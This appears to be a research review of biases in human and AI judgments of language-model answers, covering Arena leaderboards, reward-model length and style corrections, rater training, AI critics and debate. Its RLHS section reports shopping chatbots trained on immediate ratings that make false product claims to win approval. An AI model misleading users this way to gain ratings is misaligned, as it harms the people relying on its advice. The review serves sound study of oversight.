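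Surprising results have the most influence on Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose a model has 8,000 votes and wins about 70% of the time. Deleting one loss that it had only a 5% chance of suffering raises its score by about 0.1 points, so deleting two raises it by about 0.2. If that changes which model ranks first, the top two are practically tied, because the leader would be expected to beat the runner-up about 50.03% of the time.

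Huang and colleagues found the same fragility in historical basketball results, where deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. Game results don't depend on judges' preferences, so this fragility can occur without biased judges. A badly biased ranking could also be very stable. If most voters favored long answers, a verbose model might lead by 50 points and keep its place after someone deleted hundreds of votes.

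The researchers chose the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and deleting two at random would almost never change the leader. But Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, points out that a voter may have misclicked or not paid attention, and such mistakes shouldn't decide which model ranks first. Arena says it has always published confidence intervals and shown the ties they imply. A reader who treats models with overlapping intervals as tied would not be misled, but a customer who sees an advertisement for "the top-ranked model" might be.

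The top ranking on MT-Bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was harder to change. It took 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%. The researchers attribute this to the test's design, though a larger gap between the top two models would also make a ranking harder to change.

### Scores before anyone has voted

Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval estimates a new model's score in under an hour, using a reward model that Arena trained on millions of past votes. The new model answers real prompts that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the difference into a probability that a voter would choose the new model's answer. Arena combines these simulated votes with human votes on other models and labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

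To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points. A model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of votes. Even with human votes, Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable.

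These results show that AutoEval predicts votes well, but they don't show whether voters judge answers well. If voters favor a confident tone, an accurate predictor of their votes will give that tone higher scores too. Reward models can also exaggerate mild human preferences for formatting, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The high correlation suggests that any such exaggeration did not change the ranking of these models much. A harder test would use a model trained specifically to score well with AutoEval.

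### Adding accuracy to the ranking

Two weeks before AutoEval, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Arena had search agents check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In each comparison, the answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins on accuracy, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. The ranking fits one set of scores to both the votes and the accuracy results, with a default weight of 25% on accuracy.

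On ordinary chat prompts, models made an average of five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of them were true. That is roughly two false claims for every three answers. However, Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* warns that the checking is very pedantic, so some of these errors may not matter to a reader.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between voter preference and accuracy. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as accuracy received more weight. Models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, tended to rise or hold steady, while models from Anthropic and Google tended to fall or hold steady.

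The accuracy score also has limitations. It averages over an answer's claims, so an answer with two false claims out of 20 ties with an answer with one out of 10, although the first leaves the reader with twice as many false beliefs. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose, even if it is useless. Arena relies on the human votes to penalize such answers.

Arena does not think rewarding style is a mistake, since clear formatting and good prose help people understand an answer. Its main worry is that an attractive answer can hide errors. Style control addresses this indirectly, by removing credit for features that might hide errors, while the accuracy ranking checks for the errors themselves. A long, accurate answer can therefore keep credit in the accuracy ranking that it would lose under style control.

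### The French government's arena

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that the French government opened in October 2024. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. Visitors compare two anonymous models without creating an account. The site reveals the models' names and estimated energy use only after the vote, so this information can't affect it.

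The ranking also uses a Bradley–Terry model, but its votes come from a different public. Schools and universities use the site widely, and almost a third of prompts concern science, technology or education. People may avoid asking about confidential work because the government can publish their prompts. The site collects no information on age, education or profession, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the French population. Termignon and colleagues present the ranking as exploratory and educational rather than a formal benchmark.

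Termignon and colleagues list answer style among the possible biases of their site. Voters may favor answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that use more emojis, even when the information is no better. Some may vote without reading both answers carefully, and a model that responds quickly may seem more reliable. Termignon and colleagues do not estimate how large these effects are, and they say that a bias toward style is hard to separate from a genuine preference.

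They doubt that a website can easily prevent these biases while collecting votes, because many of them come from ordinary human judgment. The French government instead publishes the prompts, answers and votes so that researchers can measure the biases and try to correct them afterward. It leaves out the roughly 5% of conversations that its filter flags for personal data.

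## Can the biases be corrected in the data or the reward model?

A developer who knows that raters favor long answers can correct for it in the preference data, in the reward model or in the formula used for training. Any of these corrections requires deciding how much of the raters' preference for length is bias, which the developer can't determine from the votes alone.

### Balancing the data

The simplest correction is to discard comparisons until longer answers lose as often as they win. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the longer answer wins 80% of comparisons about changing a tire and 40% of comparisons about the capital of Australia, or 60% overall. Discarding a third of the longer answer's wins lowers these rates to 73% and 31%, and the overall rate to 50%. But these raters had no general bias toward length, so a reward model trained on the balanced data will undervalue useful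 instructions.

Curating data to remove length bias may already have gone too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they paired an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, and also with a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded.

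An older reward model did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a short wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest this caused the reversal, though they didn't retrain a model on uncurated data to check. They also cite a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues, which found that techniques for removing length bias often overcorrect and hurt later performance.

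### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added data instead of discarding it. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to exaggerate that feature. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer, so for jargon, the reward model trained on many pairs in which a plain answer beat a worse one full of jargon. They mixed in ordinary Arena comparisons to keep the training data close to normal text.

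This training reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of test pairs to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they train a reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That helps if the model rewarded the feature too much. But these models already rewarded structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy less, so the penalty moved them further from human judgments. For sycophancy, that might be an improvement, but the test can't show it because it counts any disagreement with the human majority as an error, even when the majority is biased.

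### Changing the reward model

ODIN, a 2024 method, gives a reward model two outputs. Training pushes one output to track response length and the other to predict raters' choices without tracking it. The developer then discards the length output.

Removing a score's correlation with length limits how well it can measure quality, and the limit is lower when length and quality are more closely related. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.3, a score that is uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95 with quality. If their correlation is 0.6, the limit is 0.80.

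Fein and colleagues instead edited reward models that had already been trained. A reward model computes its score from a list of internal numbers called activations. To find how a model represents hedging, they recorded its activations for plainly stated answers and for the same answers beginning with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents hedging. Subtracting the component along that direction from each answer's activations removes most of the information about hedging before the model computes a score.

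Before the edit, all five reward models favored plainly stated wrong answers over hedged ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. The edit reduced this bias in every model. Afterward, the models tended to favor plain wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording where they ranked them incorrectly, as a well-calibrated judge would.

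Similar edits reduced biases toward length and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer general test. They did not work well against sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said, which may be why a single direction doesn't capture sycophancy.

Someone still has to choose which bias to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) partly automates that choice. It learns a direction for each feature on a list, including length, confidence and sycophancy. It then finds how far it can edit the reward model's final layer for each feature before accuracy on ordinary comparisons falls too much. Given a new dataset, even one that doesn't record which answers people preferred, it ranks the features by how closely the reward model's scores follow them and how much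 each edit would change those scores, then applies the top-ranked edits.

This ranking shows which features influence the scores, but that influence may be justified. For example, when questions need detailed instructions, a good reward model should tend to score longer answers higher. The first results are still encouraging. When Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model to select answers and to train two small language models, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers less padded and less sycophantic, with comparable quality.

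### Estimating the bias during training

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, correct the training formula itself. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO) and add a number, θ, for how strongly a rater favors a chosen feature. The loss for one comparison becomes

loss = −log σ(u + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) converts log-odds into a probability. The term u is the score advantage that the language model currently gives the winning answer. If the feature is length, b is θ when only the winner counts as long, −θ when only the loser does, and 0 otherwise. Setting θ to zero gives ordinary DPO.

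Suppose θ is 0.8 and the language model does not yet favor either answer, so u is 0. Ordinary DPO then gives the longer answer a 50% chance of winning, while BA-DPO gives it σ(0.8) = 69%. Each comparison's weight in training is one minus the probability given to the actual result. In BA-DPO, a win for the longer answer therefore gets a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.5, and a win for the shorter answer gets 0.69, which is 2.2 times the weight of a win for the longer one.

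Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, counting an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Such answers won about 73% of the time. In ordinary DPO, the net push toward length at the start of training is

0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23

and with the bias term it is

0.73 × 0.31 − 0.27 × 0.69 = 0.04

The example is close to what happened, because the estimated bias settled at about 0.8 for the smaller of the paper's two main models, which has half a billion parameters. The table gives that model's results and those of R-DPO and SamPO, two earlier length corrections.

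| Training method | Average answer, in tokens | Share of DPO's added length removed | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 289 | – | – |
| DPO | 385 | – | 0.126 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for all raters | 341 | 45% | 0.019 |
| BA-DPO, a bias for each rater | 335 | 51% | 0.001 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.040 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 |

The prediction gap is the trained model's accuracy at predicting new votes when the answers differ in length, minus its accuracy when they don't. Ferrara and colleagues interpret a large positive gap as a sign that the model relies on length, and R-DPO's negative gap as a sign that it now favors short answers. But votes on answers of different lengths might be easier to predict for legitimate reasons, so a gap near zero doesn't prove the model is neutral about length.

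It is also unclear whether BA-DPO lowers answer quality. With an eight-billion-parameter model, a reward model used as the judge scored BA-DPO's answers at 6.1 and DPO's at 6.5. The judge's scores rose with length across all the methods, so the difference could be a real loss of quality or just the judge's bias toward longer answers.

### Why votes can't separate bias from quality

Suppose one rater picks the longer of two answers 73% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time. In log-odds, these preferences are 1.0 and 0.5, so the first rater favors length by 0.5 more than the second. The extra length may be worthless, in which case the raters have biases of 1.0 and 0.5. Or it may be worth 0.5, in which case the first rater has a bias of 0.5 and the second has none. Both explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes won't help us tell which is correct.

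Ferrara and colleagues prove the general result that if enough raters have judged the same comparisons, the votes determine how each rater's bias differs from the others', but not the bias they all share. The choice of how much to count as shared bias has a large effect on the trained model. With β at 0.1, treating another 0.5 of reward as quality instead of bias multiplies the model's odds of writing the longer version by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148.

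In practice, BA-DPO starts with every bias at zero and trains an existing language model, which tends to keep using the feature at about the same rate. That original rate therefore becomes the standard, even if it is already biased. A developer can instead set a target rate, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision that can't be made from the labels.

In the most impressive test of BA-DPO, each response ended with a signature, and most of the 60 simulated raters favored names associated with women. The starting model signed with women's names half the time. DPO raised this to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. Across two biases and two models, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the change that DPO caused. Keeping the starting model's rate was correct here because that model was balanced by design. Nobody knows the right length for responses, though, and a model that already pads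 its answers would keep padding them.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. That would solve the mathematical problem, but someone would first have to establish that those people are unbiased.

### Benchmarks as an outside standard

Benchmarks for reward models offer another standard. Each item is a pair of answers, one marked as better, and the reward model passes if it scores that answer higher. RM-Bench includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing length or formatting, so a reward model that relies on style will fail them. JudgeBiasBench also tests for biases of this kind.

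Liu and colleagues tested their edits on five reward models. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench and by 6.9 percentage points on JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain, 18 percentage points, was on a set of pairs they built from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. The original models chose the preferred answer in about 33% of those pairs, and the edits raised this to about 51%, which is roughly chance.

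A test made up only of cases where the bias favors the worse answer can reward overcorrection. If the better answer is always the shorter one, a reward model that always prefers shorter answers will get a perfect score. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem in their math test by checking each reward model with both a concise and a padded correct answer. This allowed them to find that some newer models penalize length.

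A developer who relies on a benchmark accepts its creators' view of which answer is better. That is fairly safe in arithmetic, where a correct answer remains correct even when padded. It is harder to justify for advice about a quarrel, or for a request where the user wanted a list. The set built from Arena votes still has some of the voters' biases, because votes decide which answer counts as better.

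### When one bias replaces another

A reward model can pass these tests and still train a worse language model. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues described earlier, a penalty on length made answers shorter but also less accurate and more confident. They call this reward bias substitution, in which training pressure that used to increase one feature moves to another.

This can happen because features of style are correlated with one another. In the simple mathematical case that Lamparth and colleagues analyze, removing length from the reward changes the average amount of any other feature by

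−(weight that length had) × (covariance of the feature with length) / β

where the covariance is measured across the answers the starting model writes. If its longer answers contain more hedges, removing the reward for length also removes hedges, and the model sounds more confident. If its longer answers tend to be better, quality falls too.

No test on a fixed set of answers can rule out that correcting for length will lower quality, because the effect depends on how length and quality covary in the answers of the language model the developer later trains. Suppose length has a weight of 1 in the reward and β is 1. If length and quality have a covariance of −0.5 in one starting model's answers and +0.5 in another's, the same correction raises average quality by 0.5 in the first and lowers it by 0.5 in the second. The reward model's benchmark score is the same in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues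 prove that this problem remains even if the benchmark's creators know the true quality of every answer.

The proof shows that benchmarks can fail in this way, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning worked. Benchmark scores are therefore informative, but they leave much of the difference in results between reward models unexplained.

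In their own experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained 12 copies of the language model, four with no length penalty, four with a moderate one, and four with a strong one that took 8 points off the reward for every 100 tokens. Accuracy on trivia questions fell only in the copies with a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The size of the decline is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the strong penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Most of the changes under the moderate penalty could be due to chance.

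The evidence that training pressure moved to confidence is weaker. Under the strong penalty, stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the model became overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the language model refused more questions. They also used only one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts.

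Ferrara and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. When they used R-DPO at its published strength, the average answer shrank to 138 tokens, but the share of answers with formatting rose to 70%, from 62% under ordinary DPO.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections by having reward models pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One, from Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a curve to the relationship between answer length and reward across all prompts, then subtracts it from the scores. As intended, this reduced the average strength of the correlation across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-64 selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116 on general questions and from 0.076 to 0.096 on math problems.

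For example, suppose answers to questions that need 500 words score 2 points higher than answers to questions that need 100, but length makes no difference among answers to the same question. The overall trend is 0.005 points per word. Subtracting it lowers a 550-word answer's score by 0.25 points relative to a 500-word answer to the same question, which introduces a bias against longer answers.

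Huang and colleagues' correction lowered answer quality on general questions for two of the five reward models and improved it slightly for two others. It also lowered one model's accuracy on math problems by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues' activation edit reduced the correlation within prompts for all five models on general questions and improved answer quality for four, but the fifth chose answers that won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original choices. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers and used a single, untuned setting for Huang and colleagues' method.

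Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing these biases. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, sometimes only in the new tests. Another 12 reported that quality improved after selection or training but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the correction improved a language model's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the resulting answers, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

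They recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers or briefly train at least two different language models, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. A correction that passes these tests could still have increased a feature that nobody measured.

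## Do better judging conditions produce better ratings?

A developer can try to collect better ratings instead of correcting biased ones afterward. The instructions alone can make a large difference. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators used rubrics to compare 100 pairs of answers. They chose the better answer 92% of the time with rubrics written by people, and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Guessing would have given about 50%.

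The human-written rubrics and the verdicts counted as correct belong to the same dataset. The 92% therefore shows that annotators can apply a clearly stated standard, but not that the standard is right.

### Asking a better question

An overall score leaves raters to weigh different merits on their own. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two reviews of a faulty program, one that describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and one that makes no mistakes but offers only two quibbles. The OpenAI researchers had contractors rate separately whether a review missed anything serious, whether it caught a particular bug, and whether it invented problems or nitpicked. Contractors agreed with one another more when shown a description of a known bug, because they only had to check whether the review mentioned it. Hosking and colleagues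 found that a checklist of errors made people's overall scores track those errors more closely.

Clearer instructions can also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a method for clarifying rubrics that uses no human judgments. The clarified rubrics led LLM judges to agree more often with each other, but no more often with people. The paper also summarizes *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), which found that adding examples and context, and asking about each criterion separately, tended to bring LLM judges into closer agreement with people, while more complex rubrics had the opposite effect.

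Raters can also learn to follow a particular standard. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare two short paths of a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. One standard is the total points each path earns. Another, called regret, is how far the decisions on each path fell short of the best available ones. The two can conflict. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way.

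Training people to calculate one of these quantities made their choices fit it significantly better than an untrained group's. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted people's choices toward adding up points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them toward regret. Each group in these tests had only nine or ten people.

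In a new game, people who had learned to add up points still did so, but people who had learned to calculate regret followed that standard no more closely than the untrained group, perhaps because they were tired. Following a standard didn't guarantee better training data either. In the original game, the reward function learned from people who had practiced adding up points performed comparatively poorly. These people judged paths in a game, so the results are weak evidence of how much similar training would improve ratings of text.

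Developers can also let raters abstain. OpenAI's contractors could decline to review a program, but they declined only 4% of tasks, usually because the task was broken or not in English. Asking for a confidence rating reveals more doubt. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read, using a debate between two language models. They were right 88% of the time overall. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. Their accuracy on the other questions must have been about

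(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 = 77%

so discarding those answers would waste useful information. A developer could instead give them less weight. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that weighting votes by confidence was the best way to combine several judges, whether they were people or language models. But this depends on confidence tracking accuracy. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

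### Experts, practice and time

Crowdworkers sometimes come close to experts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labeling hate speech on German TikTok agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. But on a set of 20 texts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers agreed with human coders less than language models did. In both studies, people classified text, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

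Experts also disagree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared two experts' ratings of 60 emotional-support answers using κ, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement was 0.80 on whether an answer was soothing but only 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64) on whether it was endorsing. A developer who hired experts to detect sycophancy might find that they disagree in the same way. Expertise also does not remove the preference for longer answers, since the experts in MultiPref still strongly favored the more verbose answer.

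More time doesn't guarantee accuracy. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code and look things up, but they found far fewer of the planted bugs than language models did. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know the software library and some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

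Practice may help more. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to check single sentences from Gemini's answers by searching the web. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time in the first round, and unaided ratings were right 82.7% of the time in a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice. But raters had slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across the later experiments, so the extra time may explain part of the improvement.

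Combining ratings helped less than it would have if raters had made independent mistakes. Each sentence in the first round had about 5.5 ratings, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally difficult, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences must have misled many raters at once.

Paying raters for accuracy doesn't remove these problems. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, but the evaluators still approved more wrong answers after the model's training. Every evaluator had the same incentive, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

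### Waiting for the consequences

Some errors become obvious only after someone acts on the answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. If a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot falsely claims that one has it, the shopper may buy it, give the chatbot a good rating and discover the mistake later.

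Liang and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train two versions of a shopping chatbot based on Llama 3 8B. A larger language model played the shopper, chose what to buy and picked which of two conversations it preferred. For one version of the chatbot, it picked right after deciding what to buy. For the other, it was first told whether the purchase met the shopper's requirement. They call the second approach reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

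They then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, about 100 for each. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers also scored how well each decision served the participant. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8.

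| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the participant | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were practically identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the chatbot that gave better advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how much the participant benefited.

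Delayed feedback works because it removes the reward for raising false hopes. A false claim about a television can improve the shopper's first impression, but it can't change the television's resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation of the outcome would help, as long as the chatbot's claims could not influence it.

The human participants tested the finished chatbots but did not supply the training feedback. The shopping task also had a clear requirement and an outcome that participants could learn within minutes. The results of advice about a quarrel may take months to appear, and they depend partly on someone the chatbot has never spoken to. Simulating them would require modeling both people, not just a list of product features.

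### Getting an AI to point out errors

A language model can help a rater by pointing out what is wrong with an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique points out that the setting is a video game. Raters who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading, so the critiques helped them find more than quibbles.

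McAleese and colleagues trained a more capable critic, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family of models. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then rated reviews of the code. CriticGPT learned to write reviews that contractors rated highly. It caught more bugs than the contractors did but also invented more problems. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and the edited reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

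The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time. But the two figures cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted incorrect critiques.

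Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, a tradeoff similar to the one with persuasive chatbots. McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings, so they could not tell which balance between the two would work best. They warn that critics could add consistent biases of their own.

A newer approach has people critique a model's critique instead of its answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 46% of a set of Chinese college-entrance math questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53% accuracy, and people who critiqued its critiques reached 56%. Judging a critique was also often quicker than solving the problem. Current models are far stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, and their mistakes may be harder to find.

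### How much help is too much?

Raters who see an AI's verdict may simply adopt it. Jain and colleagues studied this with a fact-checking model that searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The model was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, so it was more accurate than the raters overall. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters. Using people for just those sentences, 14.6% of the total, improves overall accuracy by

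0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

which takes it from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the model's work on these difficult sentences. When the model's verdict was right, unaided raters were correct 71.3% of the time. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were correct 79.3% of the time, and those who also saw its reasoning and verdict reached 86%. But when the verdict was wrong, seeing the reasoning and verdict made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters, who were correct 61.5% of the time. Raters who saw only the evidence were correct 64.0% of the time.

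Giving raters evidence alone was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved their accuracy across all the difficult sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With nine comparisons, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about one time in five even if none of the help worked. The finding that verdicts can mislead raters has stronger support.

Combining the model with raters who saw its evidence gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when it was combined with unaided raters. But the unaided ratings came from the first round. With unaided raters in the final round, who had had practice, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, so practice may account for some of the gain. By that round, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

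*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance on 122 questions where an AI model had low confidence. One kind of help from the AI raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but had no significant benefit on the 76 questions where it was wrong, which were the ones where people most needed help.

### One adviser or two?

A second AI that argues the other side may protect raters from a misleading adviser. Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The human judges couldn't see the story, but the language models advising them could, and software marked which of the models' quotations were genuine. Judges without help were right 60% of the time. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time.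 With two models debating, they were right 88% of the time, close to the 89% an earlier study had found for people with access to the text. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate when advisers debated each other, but less accurate when a single adviser argued alone. These judges were language models, so the result may not hold for people, though there is a general reason to expect that it would.

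Suppose a judge accepts a single adviser's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 34% of the time when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then the average of 90% and 66%, or 78%. A more persuasive adviser might raise the acceptance rates to 95% and 50%. The first rate has little room to rise, while the second has plenty, and accuracy falls to

(0.95 + 0.50) / 2 = 72.5%

In a Bradley–Terry model of debate, the right answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two sides' scores. If the argument for the right answer scores 1.0 and the argument for the wrong answer scores 0.6, the right answer wins 60% of the time. If better debaters triple both scores, the gap grows from 0.4 to 1.2 and the right answer wins 77% of the time. This assumes that skill helps the truthful side more, perhaps because a skilled debater can find more good evidence for a true answer. If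 skill raised both scores equally, accuracy would stay at 60%, and if it helped the false side more, accuracy would fall.

Verified quotations probably gave debaters arguing for the correct answer much of their advantage. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Ordinary preference data lacks this kind of protection. A rater sees two answers, but neither includes a rebuttal of the other, so the rater is closer to hearing from two separate advisers than to watching a debate.

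Later studies also found that debate helps people, at least on some tasks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Accuracy improved most, by 15.2%, among people with mainstream beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate substantially improved people's judgments, but when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate worked no better than a single adviser.

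Debate neither helped nor misled Jain and colleagues' raters. The debate had only one round, and the raters could search the web themselves. Khan and colleagues' judges knew only what the debaters told them about the story, so debate had more opportunity to help.

### Replacing the rater

LLM judges can agree with experts fairly well. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 73.9%. But κ was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for Gemini, so more of Gemini's agreement could have come from chance. A majority vote of three LLM judges gave 69.2% agreement, no better than the best judge alone. In *ResearchQA* (2025), rubrics reduced the gap between the best LLM judge's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

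LLM judges share some human biases and have others that humans don't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave several models pairs of similar answers and found that most favored whichever came first. It also described a bias toward long answers, but had too little data to determine whether judges favor answers they wrote themselves. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists other possible biases, including being swayed by authoritative references or majority opinion.

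*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models that judge both images and text were still sensitive to the order of the answers and even more sensitive to length. They also tended to give their own answers higher scores. A developer who uses a model to judge its own successors could therefore reward them for resembling the judge as well as for quality.

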